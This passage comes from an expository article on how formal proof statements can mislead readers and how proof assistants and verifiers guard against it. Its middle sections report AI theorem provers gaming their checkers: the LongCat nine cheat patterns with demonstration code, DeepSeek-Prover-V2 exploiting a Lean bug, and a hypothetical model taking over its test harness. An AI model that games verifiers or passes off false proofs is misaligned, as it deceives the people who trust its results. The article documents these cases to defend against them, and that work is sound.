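One term that combines both of Adams's tricks has a number called x, a truth value called x and a number called `!y. y`. The term means that there is a number x such that, for every truth value x, the number called `!y. y` equals the *number* x. This is true because the equation doesn't involve the truth value. The old HOL Light printer would show the term as `?x. !x. !y. y = x`.

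The quotation marks take care of the odd name. Four places could still carry a type: the two quantifiers and the two sides of the equation. These are some of the possible printings, under the two rules above:

| Text | How the parser interprets it | Same term? |
|---|---|---|
| `?x. !x. "!y. y" = x` | the last x belongs to `!x`, and no type is known | no |
| `?x. !(x:bool). "!y. y" = x` | the last x belongs to `!x`, so both sides are truth values | no |
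| `?x. !x. "!y. y" = (x:num)` | the last x belongs to `!x`, which now ranges over numbers | no |
| `?x. !(x:bool). "!y. y" = (x:num)` | the last x is a number, so it belongs to `?x` | yes |

In the last row, the equals sign makes the variable called `!y. y` a number because the other side is a number. The parser then looks for the quantifier that binds the last `x`. The nearest one ranges over truth values, so the parser moves outward to `?x`, whose type is not yet fixed, and gives it type `num`. All four types are now correct, although the text gives only two of them.

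No single annotation is enough here. HOL Zero's printer aims for a minimal set like this one. A simple way to find such a set is to annotate every possible place, then remove the annotations one at a time, restoring any that the parser needs to return the original term. The process ends when no more can be removed, though a different order might sometimes have left fewer annotations.

A printer could also rename the inner variable and show `?(x:num). !(x':bool). "!y. y" = x`. The text still needs two type annotations, but readers can see which quantifier the last x belongs to. In HOL, a printer can rename a variable that belongs to a quantifier because its name doesn't affect the meaning. But if it renames an unbound variable in a theorem, the text stands for a different term.

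HOL Zero aims to be Pollack-consistent and faithful, and Adams relied on careful design of a small program to achieve both. Readers still have to learn the rules, because someone who doesn't know that the parser skips quantifiers of the wrong type could easily misread the last row of the table.

HOL Zero's users mostly give up the other features of a large prover. It is a basic system, and slides from a KTH course on interactive theorem proving give it as an example of a program that people use mainly to check existing proofs. In February 2017, in his exchange with Kubota, Adams admitted that it was embarrassing not to have a paper describing the whole system yet.

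The developers of HOL Light could probably copy much of this design, since its terms are of the same kind. The design would be harder to adopt in Lean and Rocq, because their terms also contain instances, coercions and universe levels, and their users expect to define new notation freely. A minimal set of annotations would have to cover all of those, and the printer would have to recompute it whenever an import changed what the elaborator could infer.

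### Metamath Zero

Mario Carneiro's verifier Metamath Zero does without a printer. The reader and the verifier read the same file.

*Metamath Zero* describes a system in which a development consists of two files. The specification, a readable `.mm0` text file, contains the axioms, definitions and theorem statements, and can't contain proofs. The proofs are in a binary `.mmb` file. The verifier reports success if the binary file proves the statements in the specification. Authors normally work in MM1, a more comfortable language whose compiler produces the binary file. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the verifier checks its output.

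Here is a small specification, adapted from one of Carneiro's MM1 examples, with new names and without the proof:

```
provable sort formula;
term implies: formula > formula > formula;
infixr implies: $->$ prec 1;
axiom weaken (p q: formula): $ p -> q -> p $;
axiom detach (p q: formula): $ p -> q $ > $ p $ > $ q $;
theorem add_condition (p q: formula) (h: $ p $): $ q -> p $;
```

The first line introduces formulas as things one can prove. The second introduces implication, and the third gives it the symbol `->`, which groups from the right, so `p -> q -> p` means `p -> (q -> p)`. By the axiom `weaken`, if `p` is true, then `q` implies `p`. By the axiom `detach`, one may conclude `q` from `p -> q` and `p`. The theorem is that one may conclude `q -> p` from `p`, and it can be proved by applying `detach` to `weaken` and the assumption `h`.

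These six lines contain every symbol, axiom and rule that the theorem's meaning depends on. The proof file can add its own definitions and lemmas, but not axioms or primitive symbols. It refers to everything by number and stores names only for the verifier's error messages, so it can't reuse a name deceptively. An author who controls only the proof file therefore can't use shadowing, homoglyphs or notation to change how the theorem looks.

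Carneiro's motivating example is a competition to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, open to anyone, including people who submit gigabytes of machine-generated proof. The organizer writes the specification, which has to define the natural numbers and powers but not modular forms, which are needed only in the proof. A specification is generally much shorter than the full formal development. By Carneiro's count, Metamath's main library, `set.mm`, contains 29 theorems for every definition, and a typical theorem is 4.7 times the length of a typical definition, so a file without the theorems would be 99.27% shorter.

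Carneiro kept the syntax simple because the verifier has to parse the specification. Formulas stand between dollar signs, which separate the fixed part of the language from the part that authors can extend. An author can declare an infix symbol with a precedence and a direction of grouping. Any other notation must begin with a symbol of its own, as in `sum_ i < n a`. The usual notation "a ≡ b (mod n)" breaks this rule because it begins with a variable. The verifier allows automatic conversions, which are invisible as in Rocq, but it rejects a file that provides two different routes from one kind of object to another.

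These restrictions are there to rule out ambiguity, and the original Metamath system shows why that matters. Metamath has no trees. It treats a formula as a string of symbols, so what the reader sees is exactly what the verifier checks. That removes the gap Pollack worried about, but it makes the grammar critical for soundness. Suppose the grammar allowed implications without brackets, and write ⊥ for falsehood. The string ⊥ → ⊥ → ⊥ then has two interpretations:

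- ⊥ → (⊥ → ⊥) is true, because a false assumption implies anything;
- (⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥ is false, because ⊥ → ⊥ is true and ⊥ is not.

If a string has both a true and a false interpretation, a dishonest author could prove it under the true one and then use it under the false one to derive a contradiction. Metamath's library avoids this because its grammar is unambiguous, but no program can decide whether any given grammar is ambiguous. Metamath Zero therefore returned to representing formulas as trees and added a parser simple enough to guarantee that no string has more than one parse.

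The parser doesn't prevent confusing specifications. An earlier version had only operators that did not group in either direction, and it didn't rank every pair of operators. Carneiro dropped this design because it complicated the parser. A specification can now declare a subtraction that groups from the right. The declaration is visible in the file, but readers have to notice it. According to the Metamath Zero repository, there is no substitute for people appraising the definitions and final theorems.

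Carneiro also wanted to prove the verifier itself correct, down to the machine code. His theorem is that if the verifier succeeds on an input string, then the string parses as a well-formed specification and all its theorems are provable. Because the theorem is about the characters of the input, it covers the parser, which most soundness theorems leave out. As of 2019 he had formalized the statement but not proved it. He pointed out that a verifier that always failed would satisfy it too, so people also have to run the program and see it succeed.

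The MM1 compiler can generate a specification from an author's working file, so that authors don't have to write the statements twice. Carneiro noticed that this brings the old problem back, since readers would then be trusting a file written by an untrusted program. For his arithmetic library, he wrote the specification by hand, kept it next to the working file, and had the software check that the two matched. Any change to an axiom or a statement is then easy to see in the version history.

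Carnap, a system for teaching logic, now has a proof compiler and a verifier based on Metamath Zero, both of which can run in a web browser. According to *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026), adding a new logic requires only declarations in Metamath Zero's language and no change to trusted code.

Metamath Zero's restrictions are a much greater burden for research mathematics. Each file has a fixed, finite list of sorts, and there is no way to build new types from old ones. A statement that begins "for every ring R" is routine in Lean, which fills in the operations through type classes. In Metamath Zero the user has to build rings out of sets or numbers and name the operations explicitly. Carneiro listed ease of use as a goal but said he would compromise on it.

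Lean could keep its own language and translate finished theorems into a format like this one, but the statements would need work. Carneiro went in the opposite direction, translating Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions from Metamath's library into Lean by way of Metamath Zero. Most of the proof was translated automatically, but he had to rewrite the statement in ordinary Lean style and prove that Metamath's natural numbers correspond to Lean's. Translating Mathlib's theorems would need a similar argument for every definition that a statement uses.

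### Candle

Candle is a version of HOL Light that its developers have proved sound as a running program. It runs on CakeML, a proven-correct compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML. The main result in *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) is that every exported fact the machine-code program produces is valid in higher-order logic, the logic that HOL Light uses. An extended version, *Candle* (2025), makes the same claim.

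This rules out attacks through the implementation language, such as the altered name that let Adams prove `F` in HOL Light. `F` isn't valid, so by Candle's soundness theorem no script can make Candle export it, even by altering names.

The sentence covers only *exported facts*. Candle is interactive and runs whatever ML code the user types, so a one-line script can print `|- F` without proving anything, and no theorem could guarantee that every line of output is true.

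The theorem about Candle, as Abrahamsson and colleagues summarize it, concerns validity and implies neither the round trip nor Pollack-consistency. It is valid that any two elements of `U` are equal, but displaying this as `!x y. x = y` would mislead a reader of Candle as much as a reader of HOL Light. CakeML describes Candle's sources as a copy of HOL Light's with some files patched, so its ordinary display presumably behaves in many of the same ways. To extend the guarantee to the display, the developers would have to fix one printer and one parser, prove that they satisfy the round-trip condition, and prevent scripts from replacing them.

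Candle's users give up very little notation. Its developers wanted it to feel as close to HOL Light as possible, according to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, and it accepts the same variant of OCaml syntax. The burden falls on the developers. In 2019 Carneiro put the time to check the proof of the CakeML compiler at around 14 hours, and anyone who changes verified code has to repair its proof. To do the same, Lean's and Rocq's developers would need a verified compiler for the languages they write their provers in, as well as a soundness proof for a more complicated logic.

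The developers verified Candle entirely in HOL4, so anyone who wants to know exactly what the theorem about Candle says has to read it in HOL4. By default, HOL4 doesn't write out a theorem's hypotheses when it displays the theorem.

### Lean's round-trip option

Lean has a setting, `pp.analyze`, with much the same purpose as Wiedijk's proposal. It is off by default. When it is on, the top-down analyzer examines a term before the delaborator does and marks the places that need an annotation. Lean's documentation says that the analyzer aims for the fewest annotations that let Lean elaborate the text correctly, but that it is currently "neither sound nor complete". The text may therefore still fail to elaborate to the original term, and it may contain many unnecessary annotations.

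The setting is meant for theorems like `below`. The default display, `∃ x, x < 0`, does not determine the type of x, so the analyzer has to detect this and add `Int`.

Wiedijk's printer would determine this by parsing the text. The analyzer instead predicts what the elaborator will need, and its predictions go wrong when the two no longer match. In the thread that Glöckle started in 2024, Kyle Miller said that the analyzer had "drifted a bit" and surely had problems. A test from May of that year had already exposed one. With the setting on, Lean printed a statement about an integer as `0 ≤ ↑n`. The arrow marks a conversion but doesn't show the target type, and when Lean elaborated the text again, it dropped the conversion and produced `0 ≤ n`, a statement about natural numbers. Lean now has a separate option, `pp.coercions.types`, that prints the target type.

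Notation from libraries causes further trouble. Nowak (2025), in *pp.analyze for summation notation*, added up the members of `Fin 3`, a type that contains just 0, 1 and 2. Even with `pp.analyze` on, Lean displayed the equation as

```
∑ i, ↑i = 3
```

which doesn't specify the range of i. The problem had come to light when a newcomer couldn't get a rewriting step to match a goal that looked identical. Nowak went looking in the code that prints finite sums, and about two hours later he posted a link to a change. Library authors who write their own printing rules have to make each rule cooperate with the analyzer, and it is easy to forget.

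People who pass Lean's output to other programs care most about this. Pu (2025), in *pretty printing that preserves types*, wanted to extract the goals from unfinished proofs as separate lemmas, partly so that AI models could work on them in parallel. Other users told him that complete accuracy was hard to achieve, for several reasons:

- the term may contain an instance other than the one Lean would find by itself;
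- a universe level may still be undetermined;
- the author may have supplied an implicit argument by hand;
- Lean may fail to elaborate a complicated expression in its default order, even if nothing is missing.

Pu suggested that Lean check each printing rule as it applies it, and print the raw expression from the first point where the check fails. This is close to Wiedijk's proposal, applied to parts of a formula. The check would have to compare terms and not just their types, since `foo 13` and `1` are both natural numbers.

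Lean's developers have considered a similar approach. Lean can already apply printing options to a single subterm. Automatic refinement would use this feature, but Lean's documentation still lists that refinement as unfinished.

Speed is an obstacle to checking printed formulas by elaborating them again. Lean's editor display shows the current goal and its hypotheses, and updates them as the user moves through a proof. If a goal has twenty hypotheses, Lean would have to elaborate at least twenty extra formulas for each update, and more whenever an attempt failed. Elaboration can involve long searches for instances. It also runs code that the file's author may have written, so a dishonest author could make the check succeed. For honest users the gain is modest, because they usually know what they are proving.

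None of this matters much for a single theorem, and a reader can run Wiedijk's procedure on one by hand. For `below`, she would start with the default display:

```
example : ∃ x, x < 0 := below
```

Lean should reject this line, since it interprets the statement as one about natural numbers. She then turns on `pp.funBinderTypes`, repeats the `#check` and copies the new text:

```
example : ∃ (x : Int), x < 0 := below
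```

Lean should accept this one. If she does this in a separate file, any notation or instance that the author marked `local` won't affect the result.

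## Have untrusted authors, including AI systems, passed off one theorem as another?

Most of the misleading theorems described so far are demonstrations. Rute, Lam and Baliuka explained their tricks where they posted them. Lee's one-line proof reads like a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lee had made every power equal to 1, which turns the equation into 1 + 1 = 1. Lee called this cheating in the same message, and also wrote that the trick would be much harder to notice in a long file and that someone could do it by accident.

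The clearest record of altered theorems that weren't demonstrations comes from the training of an AI model.

### Nine patterns in a prover's files

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that a team at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, trained to write Lean proofs. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is adjusted to make the successful ones more likely. The team used Lean to determine which attempts succeeded. One prover learned to write files that compiled without proving the problem, and the team sorted its cheats into nine patterns.

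The code printed for each pattern is the team's own demonstration, not the model's output, and the list gives kinds of cheating, not how often each occurred. The examples use a problem from the 2025 Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Take a nonempty set S of positive integers such that, whenever n is in S, every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ is in S too. Must S contain every positive integer? The answer is yes, so the formal statement says that `True` is equivalent to the claim:

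```
theorem putnam_2025_b3 : True ↔ ∀ S : Set ℕ, S.Nonempty →
    (∀ n ∈ S, 0 < n) →
    (∀ n ∈ S, ∀ d : ℕ, 0 < d → d ∣ (2025 ^ n - 15 ^ n) → d ∈ S) →
    S = {n : ℕ | 0 < n}
```

One of the cheats adds a single line above the theorem:

```
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

This makes `d ∣ m` true for any two natural numbers. S has at least one element n, and every positive d "divides" 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, so every positive d is in S. The proof takes a few lines and uses no number theory. The trick is the same as in Rute's example, where addition multiplies, and `#check` should print the same text as for the genuine problem.

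Here are all nine patterns, with a check that should expose each one:

| Cheat | Demonstration | Changes the statement? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the theorem, keep its name | `putnam_2025_b3 : True ↔ True` | yes | `#check` |
| Stop the compiler early | `#exit` above the real theorem | no, Lean never reads it | `#check` from a file that imports this one |
| Assume something unproved | an axiom that states `False` | no | `#print axioms` |
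| Add macros or notation | new syntax that bypasses normal elaboration | it can | compare the full term with a reference statement |
| Switch off safety checks | an `unsafe` definition that relies on itself | no | `#print`, which should show the word `unsafe` |
| Add a global variable | a contradictory assumption | yes | `#check` |
| Redefine a familiar function | `pow` that always returns 0 | yes | `#print pow` |
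| Add a local instance | every number divides every other | yes | `pp.explicit` |
| Alter a definition supplied with the problem | `year` equal to 15 instead of 2025 | yes | `#print year` |

The seventh and ninth demonstrations are for a slightly different, hypothetical problem that uses a function `pow` or a constant `year`. Both reduce the difference to 0, which every number divides.

A person would spot the first pattern at once, but an automatic grader that only looks for a theorem with the right name and no error messages would accept it. The team found the cheats by parsing the files and comparing their structure with the original problems, then made this comparison part of the training reward. The team's prompts also tell the model not to change the target theorem, add axioms, or introduce a false lemma to derive a contradiction when the target turns out to be unprovable.

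According to its developers, an AI model has produced altered statements under their original names. A program accepted the files, but nothing in the developers' account suggests that a mathematician accepted one.

### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 case

The best-known incident was different in kind. On April 30, 2025, Jiang (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, reported on the Lean Zulip that a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had set a record on PutnamBench, a collection of several hundred Putnam problems stated in Lean. The model's larger version had solved 49 of 658. According to *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), a version about a hundredth of the size had solved 13 that the larger one had not. The paper presented this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". The small model's proofs often converted whole numbers into cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, and back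 again with the function `Cardinal.toNat`.

On May 1 Wang Jingting pointed out that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?`, Lean's search command, and otherwise proved almost nothing. Other users ran the proofs and found them incomplete. Zhu then traced the problem to the `apply?` fault in Lean 4.9.0 described earlier. `Cardinal.toNat` can leave a universe level undetermined, which causes the kind of error that this fault hid.

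These files used the statements that the benchmark supplied, and Lean never recorded a theorem from them, so they didn't disguise one. Lean's front end, which compiles a file and reports messages, had failed to report an error, and DeepSeek's software treated the lack of an error as success.

The fault had little effect on the results. Users rechecked the 439 solutions that DeepSeek had published for miniF2F, a benchmark of school-level competition problems, and only one relied on the fault. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked the 49 Putnam proofs with SafeVerify, a tool that compares each submission with a trusted statement, and all of them passed. He also compared the statements with the original problems and found two with slight mistakes that made them much easier than intended. With those corrected, the model had solved 47 of 657 problems, still a record.

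In the summer of 2025 DeepSeek revised its paper and acknowledged that the small model had used the fault to pass several Putnam problems, but said the larger model's output didn't show this behavior. SafeVerify's author, who posts as GasStationManager, doubted that. The faulty miniF2F proof had disappeared from the published solutions, and the larger model's score in that category had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17. This suggests that the larger model had written the faulty proof.

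People on Zulip also disagreed about whether the model had learned the trick or stumbled on it. Zhu first called the combination a coincidence, then took that back because the small model used `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue". Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, said that version's checker had relied on Lean's warning messages and the new version's probably did too. He also said he had never seen `apply?` in the older model's proofs.

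### Why training rewards any gap in the checker

Reinforcement learning rewards a file that the checker wrongly accepts as much as it rewards a real proof. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes Kimina Lean Server, a checker built for this kind of work. It takes a complete Lean file and returns whether the file compiled, any error messages and any use of `sorry`. None of these identifies the theorem, so a proof of a trivial statement with the right name would earn the full reward unless something else compares the statement with the problem.

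Even a rare cheat can account for about half of a model's accepted proofs. Suppose a model makes a million attempts at hard problems. In 999,000 of them it tries to write an honest proof and succeeds one time in a thousand. In the other 1,000 it happens to write something that the checker always wrongly accepts. The checker then accepts about 999 honest proofs and 1,000 cheats.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Rewarded |
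|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 999,000 | 0.1% | 999 |
| Cheating | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

Cheating accounts for 1,000 of a million attempts but half of the rewarded ones. Training makes rewarded attempts more likely, so the next round contains far more cheating. If 80% of the honest attempts had succeeded, they would have earned about 799,000 rewards, and the 1,000 cheats would hardly have mattered.

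By this reasoning, the pressure to cheat is greatest on problems that the model can't solve. The DeepSeek case fits, since the fault appeared in one miniF2F proof but in several Putnam proofs by the weaker model. But Rute wondered why `apply?` wasn't more common, given that it could "solve" any problem. Another user guessed that the training hadn't gone on long enough for the model to settle on it.

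Similar things happen outside theorem proving. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model has to work out a general rule from labeled examples. It found that training against an automatic verifier led to answers that met the verifier's criteria without the reasoning the task was meant to require. It also lists earlier reports of models overwriting tests or deleting checks that their code was failing in programming tasks.

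More capable models don't necessarily cheat more. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained models with a reward for making one kind of claim, such as that a program was correct, whether or not the claim was true and with no evidence required. The honest alternative was to produce a certificate that a program could check, and models that were better at this bluffed less. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which more capable systems exploited a faulty reward more. The two findings are compatible if what matters is how often honesty is rewarded compared with cheating, as in the table above.

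Developers can close the gap by comparing the submitted statement with the original, as the LongCat team did, but training requires an enormous number of fast checks. *AXLE* (2026) describes a service that rejects a proof of a weakened or restated theorem. Its developers chose not to defend against certain rare attacks, including code that puts unchecked declarations directly into Lean's records. If a model trained against such a service found one of those attacks, training would reward the model for using it.

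A model can also earn rewards without doing the mathematics when the problem it is given contains an error. Rute noted that DeepSeek's revised paper included a proof that exploited contradictory assumptions in a formal version of an olympiad problem. The model had proved exactly the statement it received.

### Wrong theorems that nobody meant to pass off

AI systems also change theorems when no checker rewards them for it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) edited a number or a symbol in a problem and checked whether models' Lean versions kept the edit. Across four models and two sets of problems, 17% to 55% of outputs reverted to the original problem after a number was edited, and 10% to 41% after a symbol was edited, excluding outputs that followed neither version. Someone who changes a 5 to a 7 in a well-known exercise could therefore get back a correct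 proof about 5. The models had presumably seen many of the original problems in training.

In *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026), a researcher announced a Lean proof, written with AI help, about natural latents, which are roughly variables that capture what several observed quantities have in common. Another contributor used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem from two observed quantities to any number, read the formal statements and definitions, and was happy with them. Later, while answering a question about which measure of error the proof used, the contributor noticed that the theorem was about weak natural latents instead of strong ones, as intended.

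The two kinds differ in how much a person must observe to recover the variable:

- for a strong natural latent, any single observed quantity is enough;
- for a weak one, it takes all of them except one.

With two quantities, "all except one" means one, so the definitions coincide and the original theorem covered both. With three, they differ. The contributor later added proofs for both definitions and everything in between.

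The same discussion contains a smaller mismatch, in which someone announced that an AI model had lowered the theorem's constant from 1771 to 698. Another AI model reviewed the files and reported that they proved the lower number, but that the main theorems other people would import still gave 1771. One participant mentioned seeing AI systems add assumptions to make a proof easier. That person had independently written a formal statement of the original conjecture, without AI, and confirmed that the announced proof could be adapted to prove it.

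### Amateurs and bounties

Anyone with a chatbot can now produce something that looks like a formal proof of a famous conjecture. Lean users had expected this to cause trouble, and in December 2025 Rute (2025) reviewed the problems so far in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*. He wrote that amateurs' files usually didn't compile and that attempts to exploit Lean's quirks to make a proof look believable had been rare so far, though he expected more of them. Boris Alexeev, who had himself posted proofs that used `native_decide` without knowing the risks, thought the biggest problem among honest authors was formal statements that didn't match the informal ones.

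Money changes people's incentives much as rewards do for models. In the same thread, Niels Voss compiled a history of earlier discussions. In November 2024, GasStationManager was building a site where users could post problems and have a machine check the solutions, and others found ways to exploit it. That same month, someone proposed paying automatic bounties for Lean proofs. Mario Carneiro objected that Lean wasn't designed for this and that payment would encourage people to look for exploits. Voss argued that this might not be inherently bad.

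Two widely noticed false proofs in 2026 displayed the theorems they claimed to prove accurately, so a reader could be misled only about whether those theorems had been proved. The supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture depended on a kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a very short Lean file in which Fermat's theorem had the blue check marks of a proved result. The security company had found the flaw while testing an AI tool for reviewing code. For a certain input, Lean's logical definition of a text-slicing function returned an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both, through `native_decide`, could show that an empty string equals a nonempty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The `#print axioms` command exposed the problem by listing an extra axiom.

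Some of the worst possibilities are still hypothetical. In Rute's thread, Timothy Chow imagined a government trying to convince the world that its new encryption method was provably secure. In the DeepSeek thread, Deming Xu suggested that a model could use Lean's ability to run other programs to take over the software testing it and make that software always report success. Zhu thought this very unlikely because models wouldn't have seen it in training. Alex Meiburg replied that a model would certainly have seen Lean code that talks to the operating system, and that it might start by calling Python for an innocent calculation and get rewarded for that. Zhu accepted the criticism, and Meiburg agreed that there was no need to worry until someone saw a model make such a call.

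### A bet on the next case

In 2026 two specialists who expect AI models to cheat made a bet about whether people would notice. Max has worked with formal methods for about eight years. Thomas writes and reviews metaprograms, the code that extends Lean from within, for the Mathlib Initiative. They bet $256, which the loser will pay to a charity of the winner's choice. Max wins if all of this happens within a year of the announcement:

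- someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers that checks a proof against a trusted statement;
- at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on the Lean Zulip;
- it turns out to be flawed, and finding this out takes at least 48 hours.

Comparator should stop submissions that redefine notation, names or instances, so any flaw that gets past it is most likely a subtle mistake in the trusted statement or an exploited bug in Lean.

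Max points to the money going into reinforcement learning on tasks that a machine can check, of which theorem proving is perhaps the best example. Such training has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean would be an exception. He wonders whether OpenAI found some of the bugs it reported to Lean's developers because a model was exploiting them. He learned from his background in security that nobody can guarantee a system is safe, and he doubts that reviewers will catch every cleverly hidden flaw.

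Thomas agrees with nearly all of this, including that more soundness bugs will turn up and that models will use them, but he is betting that people who inspect the proofs will catch the false ones. A false proof has to stay convincing under every method of inspection, and Lean's users can write new methods at any time. The Collatz disproof got a malformed definition past the kernel, but writing the same definition as ordinary source code produces an error. Code that changes how Lean behaves also needs distinctive commands, which a text search can often find. Comparator exports the finished terms to a plain data file that can't run code, so experts can study a suspicious proof without its author's code interfering.

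He worries most about size. Experts can audit a short file by hand, but AI systems can write a hundred million lines, and a small exploit could be anywhere in them. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem already runs to 13 million lines of Lean. Thomas also concedes that he has given little thought to attacks through the trusted statement.

So far the record favors Thomas. Wang Jingting questioned the DeepSeek proofs less than a day after Jiang's announcement, and the Collatz disproof didn't survive review either, but both were short enough to read. The natural-latents mistake is closer to what Max has in mind, because a competent person approved the statements and the error surfaced only through a chance question. The bet's terms also favor Thomas, because Max can win only if someone finds the flaw. A false proof that fooled everyone for the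 whole year would count as a win for Thomas.

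## How can a submitted proof be checked without relying on its display?

Flyspeck's contributors wrote about 500,000 lines of proof script, more than any reviewer could read closely, and HOL Light's display could mislead a reviewer who looked only at the final theorem. Adams proposed a way around both problems, which he called proof auditing, and tried it on the main part of the project. He thought that rerunning the scripts and watching the output scroll past showed very little. An auditor should instead:

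1. replay the project in the original prover and identify the final theorem;
2. record the individual inferences, export them to files, and replay the files in a system she trusts;
3. examine that system's display settings, its axioms, and the final theorem with all its supporting definitions.

The second step avoids the risk of a bogus printer because the trusted system doesn't run the scripts. It only repeats the inferences listed in an exported file. The auditor doesn't have to trust the exporting software either. If it recorded a proof of the wrong theorem, she would see that when she read the theorem in the trusted system.

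The trusted system must display formulas reliably, and Adams chose his own HOL Zero. Recording the proof took about seven hours, twice as long as running the scripts normally, and replaying it in HOL Zero took another six. As a further check, he replayed it in a fresh copy of HOL Light, which took half an hour and gave the same results.

### Reading the final theorem

Adams looked at HOL Zero's display settings first. The project had declared many infix operators, and he had to know how tightly they bind to read the formulas correctly. The list of axioms was the standard one, so nobody had added an assumption that way. The final theorem derived `the_kepler_conjecture` from three assumptions that other parts of Flyspeck establish. The definition behind that name is, with `&` for the conversion from natural to real numbers:

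```
the_kepler_conjecture <=>
  (!V. packing V
       ==> (?c. !r. &1 <= r
              ==> &(CARD (V INTER ball (vec 0, r)))
                  <= pi * r pow 3 / sqrt (&18) + c * r pow 2))
```

`V` is the set of centers of spheres of radius 1. `CARD` counts the centers within distance r of the origin. So for every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the count is at most πr³/√18 + cr².

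The conjecture is usually about density: no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. To connect the two, divide by r³:

count / r³ ≤ π/√18 + c/r

Each small sphere has volume 4π/3 and the large one has volume 4πr³/3, so the left-hand side is the total volume of the counted spheres divided by the volume of the large one. As r grows, c/r approaches zero, leaving a bound of 74%. The c/r term is needed because small regions can be more than 74% full. For example, when r = 1, a single sphere at the origin fills the whole region. Some counted spheres extend beyond the large one, and Adams assumed that they make no difference in the limit.

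The order of `?c` and `!r` is worth checking. Because `?c` comes first, one constant has to work for every radius. If the order were reversed, anyone could pick an enormous c for each radius separately, and the theorem would be trivial.

Then comes the definition of `packing`:

```
packing S <=> (!u v. S u /\ S v /\ ~(u = v) ==> &2 <= dist (u,v))
```

The definition requires any two different centers to be at least 2 apart, which is right for spheres of radius 1 that may touch but not overlap. If it had required 3, the final theorem would have looked the same but been much weaker.

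Adams stopped there. A full audit would also cover `vec`, `ball`, `dist`, `CARD` and whatever their definitions use. It would have to bring in the rest of Flyspeck too, which he thought might take a month of computing. He had worked on Flyspeck himself, so by his own standard his audit was not independent.

Adams also showed how little an auditor would gain by reading the scripts. Early in the paper he printed a short extract from Flyspeck, and he later revealed that he had altered it. Flyspeck has a helper function, `eval`, that runs text as OCaml code and allows the result to be treated as any type of object, including a theorem. Adams stored the false equation x⁴ = x² in a form that looks like a theorem in the computer's memory and added `eval "x"` to a list of rewriting rules. HOL Light then accepted a trigonometric formula with a fourth power where the true one has a square. A text search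 wouldn't have helped much, because the name `eval` occurs more than 30 times elsewhere in the scripts with unrelated meanings. But the script fails in the version of HOL Light that records proofs, so an auditor would find the problem in step 2.

In *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, Chow (2025) asked whether Lean 4 could export a proof for separate software to check. He suspected that this check might not be fully independent, because both programs would probably use the same version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers.

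### Comparing terms instead of reading them

Adams's auditor still reads a display, although a better one. If someone trustworthy has already stated the theorem in the same prover, a program can compare that statement with the submitted theorem, so nobody has to read the submission.

The program has to compare the two statements and all the definitions they depend on. In the altered Putnam problem where `year` means 15 instead of 2025, the statement's term contains only the name `year`, so it is identical to the original, and comparing the statements alone would miss the change.

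Rob Lewis wrote a tool of this kind for university courses. According to Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a page in Lean's online package index, the instructor states a theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof and says how many points it is worth. A student earns the points by filling in a proof of a theorem with the same type, using only allowed axioms. The instructor can shorten the list of axioms for one exercise. In an example, students must prove that if double negations always cancel, every proposition is true or false:

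```
(∀ p : Prop, ¬¬p → p) → (∀ p : Prop, p ∨ ¬p)
```

The instructor forbids the axiom of choice here. Lean's library uses that axiom to prove the right-hand side without the left-hand side, so a student could otherwise cite the library.

The autograder can also grade definitions, which is harder because a correct function can take many forms. It tries to prove that the student's function equals the instructor's, using tactics the instructor selects. The feature is experimental and doesn't cover types students define themselves.

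### SafeVerify

SafeVerify compares two `.olean` files, the compiled form in which Lean stores definitions and theorems. One comes from the trusted reference file and the other from the submission. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* gives the checks, which are roughly these:

1. Run the contents of both files through the kernel again, as lean4checker does, and use only the result.
2. For everything declared in the reference file, find something in the submission with the same name, kind (theorem, definition and so on) and type.
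3. Require definitions to have the same bodies, unless the reference version depends on `sorry`.
4. Reject anything that uses an axiom other than Lean's three standard ones.

Step 2 exposes the instance that makes addition multiply, and step 3 exposes the altered `year`.

The exception in step 3 is for problems in which the solver supplies a function as well as a proof. It can leave a loophole if the person who writes the reference file isn't careful:

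```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := sorry
def Correct : Prop := ∀ n, double n = n + n
theorem double_correct : Correct := sorry
```

`Correct` mentions `double`, so it depends on `sorry` too, and the submission may change it. By these rules SafeVerify should accept

```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := 0
def Correct : Prop := True
theorem double_correct : Correct := trivial
```

Reservoir suggests making the specification take a function as its input. If the file defines `Correct (f : Nat → Nat)` as `∀ n, f n = n + n` and states the theorem as `Correct double`, the specification no longer mentions `double` and the submission can't change it.

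In May 2025 Rute asked whether Mario Carneiro could break SafeVerify. Carneiro thought it looked good but noticed that it rechecked only the submitted file and trusted its imports. A submission in two files could therefore hide anything in the imported file. GasStationManager's own website accepted only single files, so all the imports came from the site's copy of Lean.

SafeVerify also leaves its users to guard against malicious code in a submission. Someone has to compile the submission first, and compiling a Lean file runs whatever code its author put there. In the same thread, Niels Voss warned that this code could be a virus that alters Lean itself to accept certain proofs from then on.

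### Comparator

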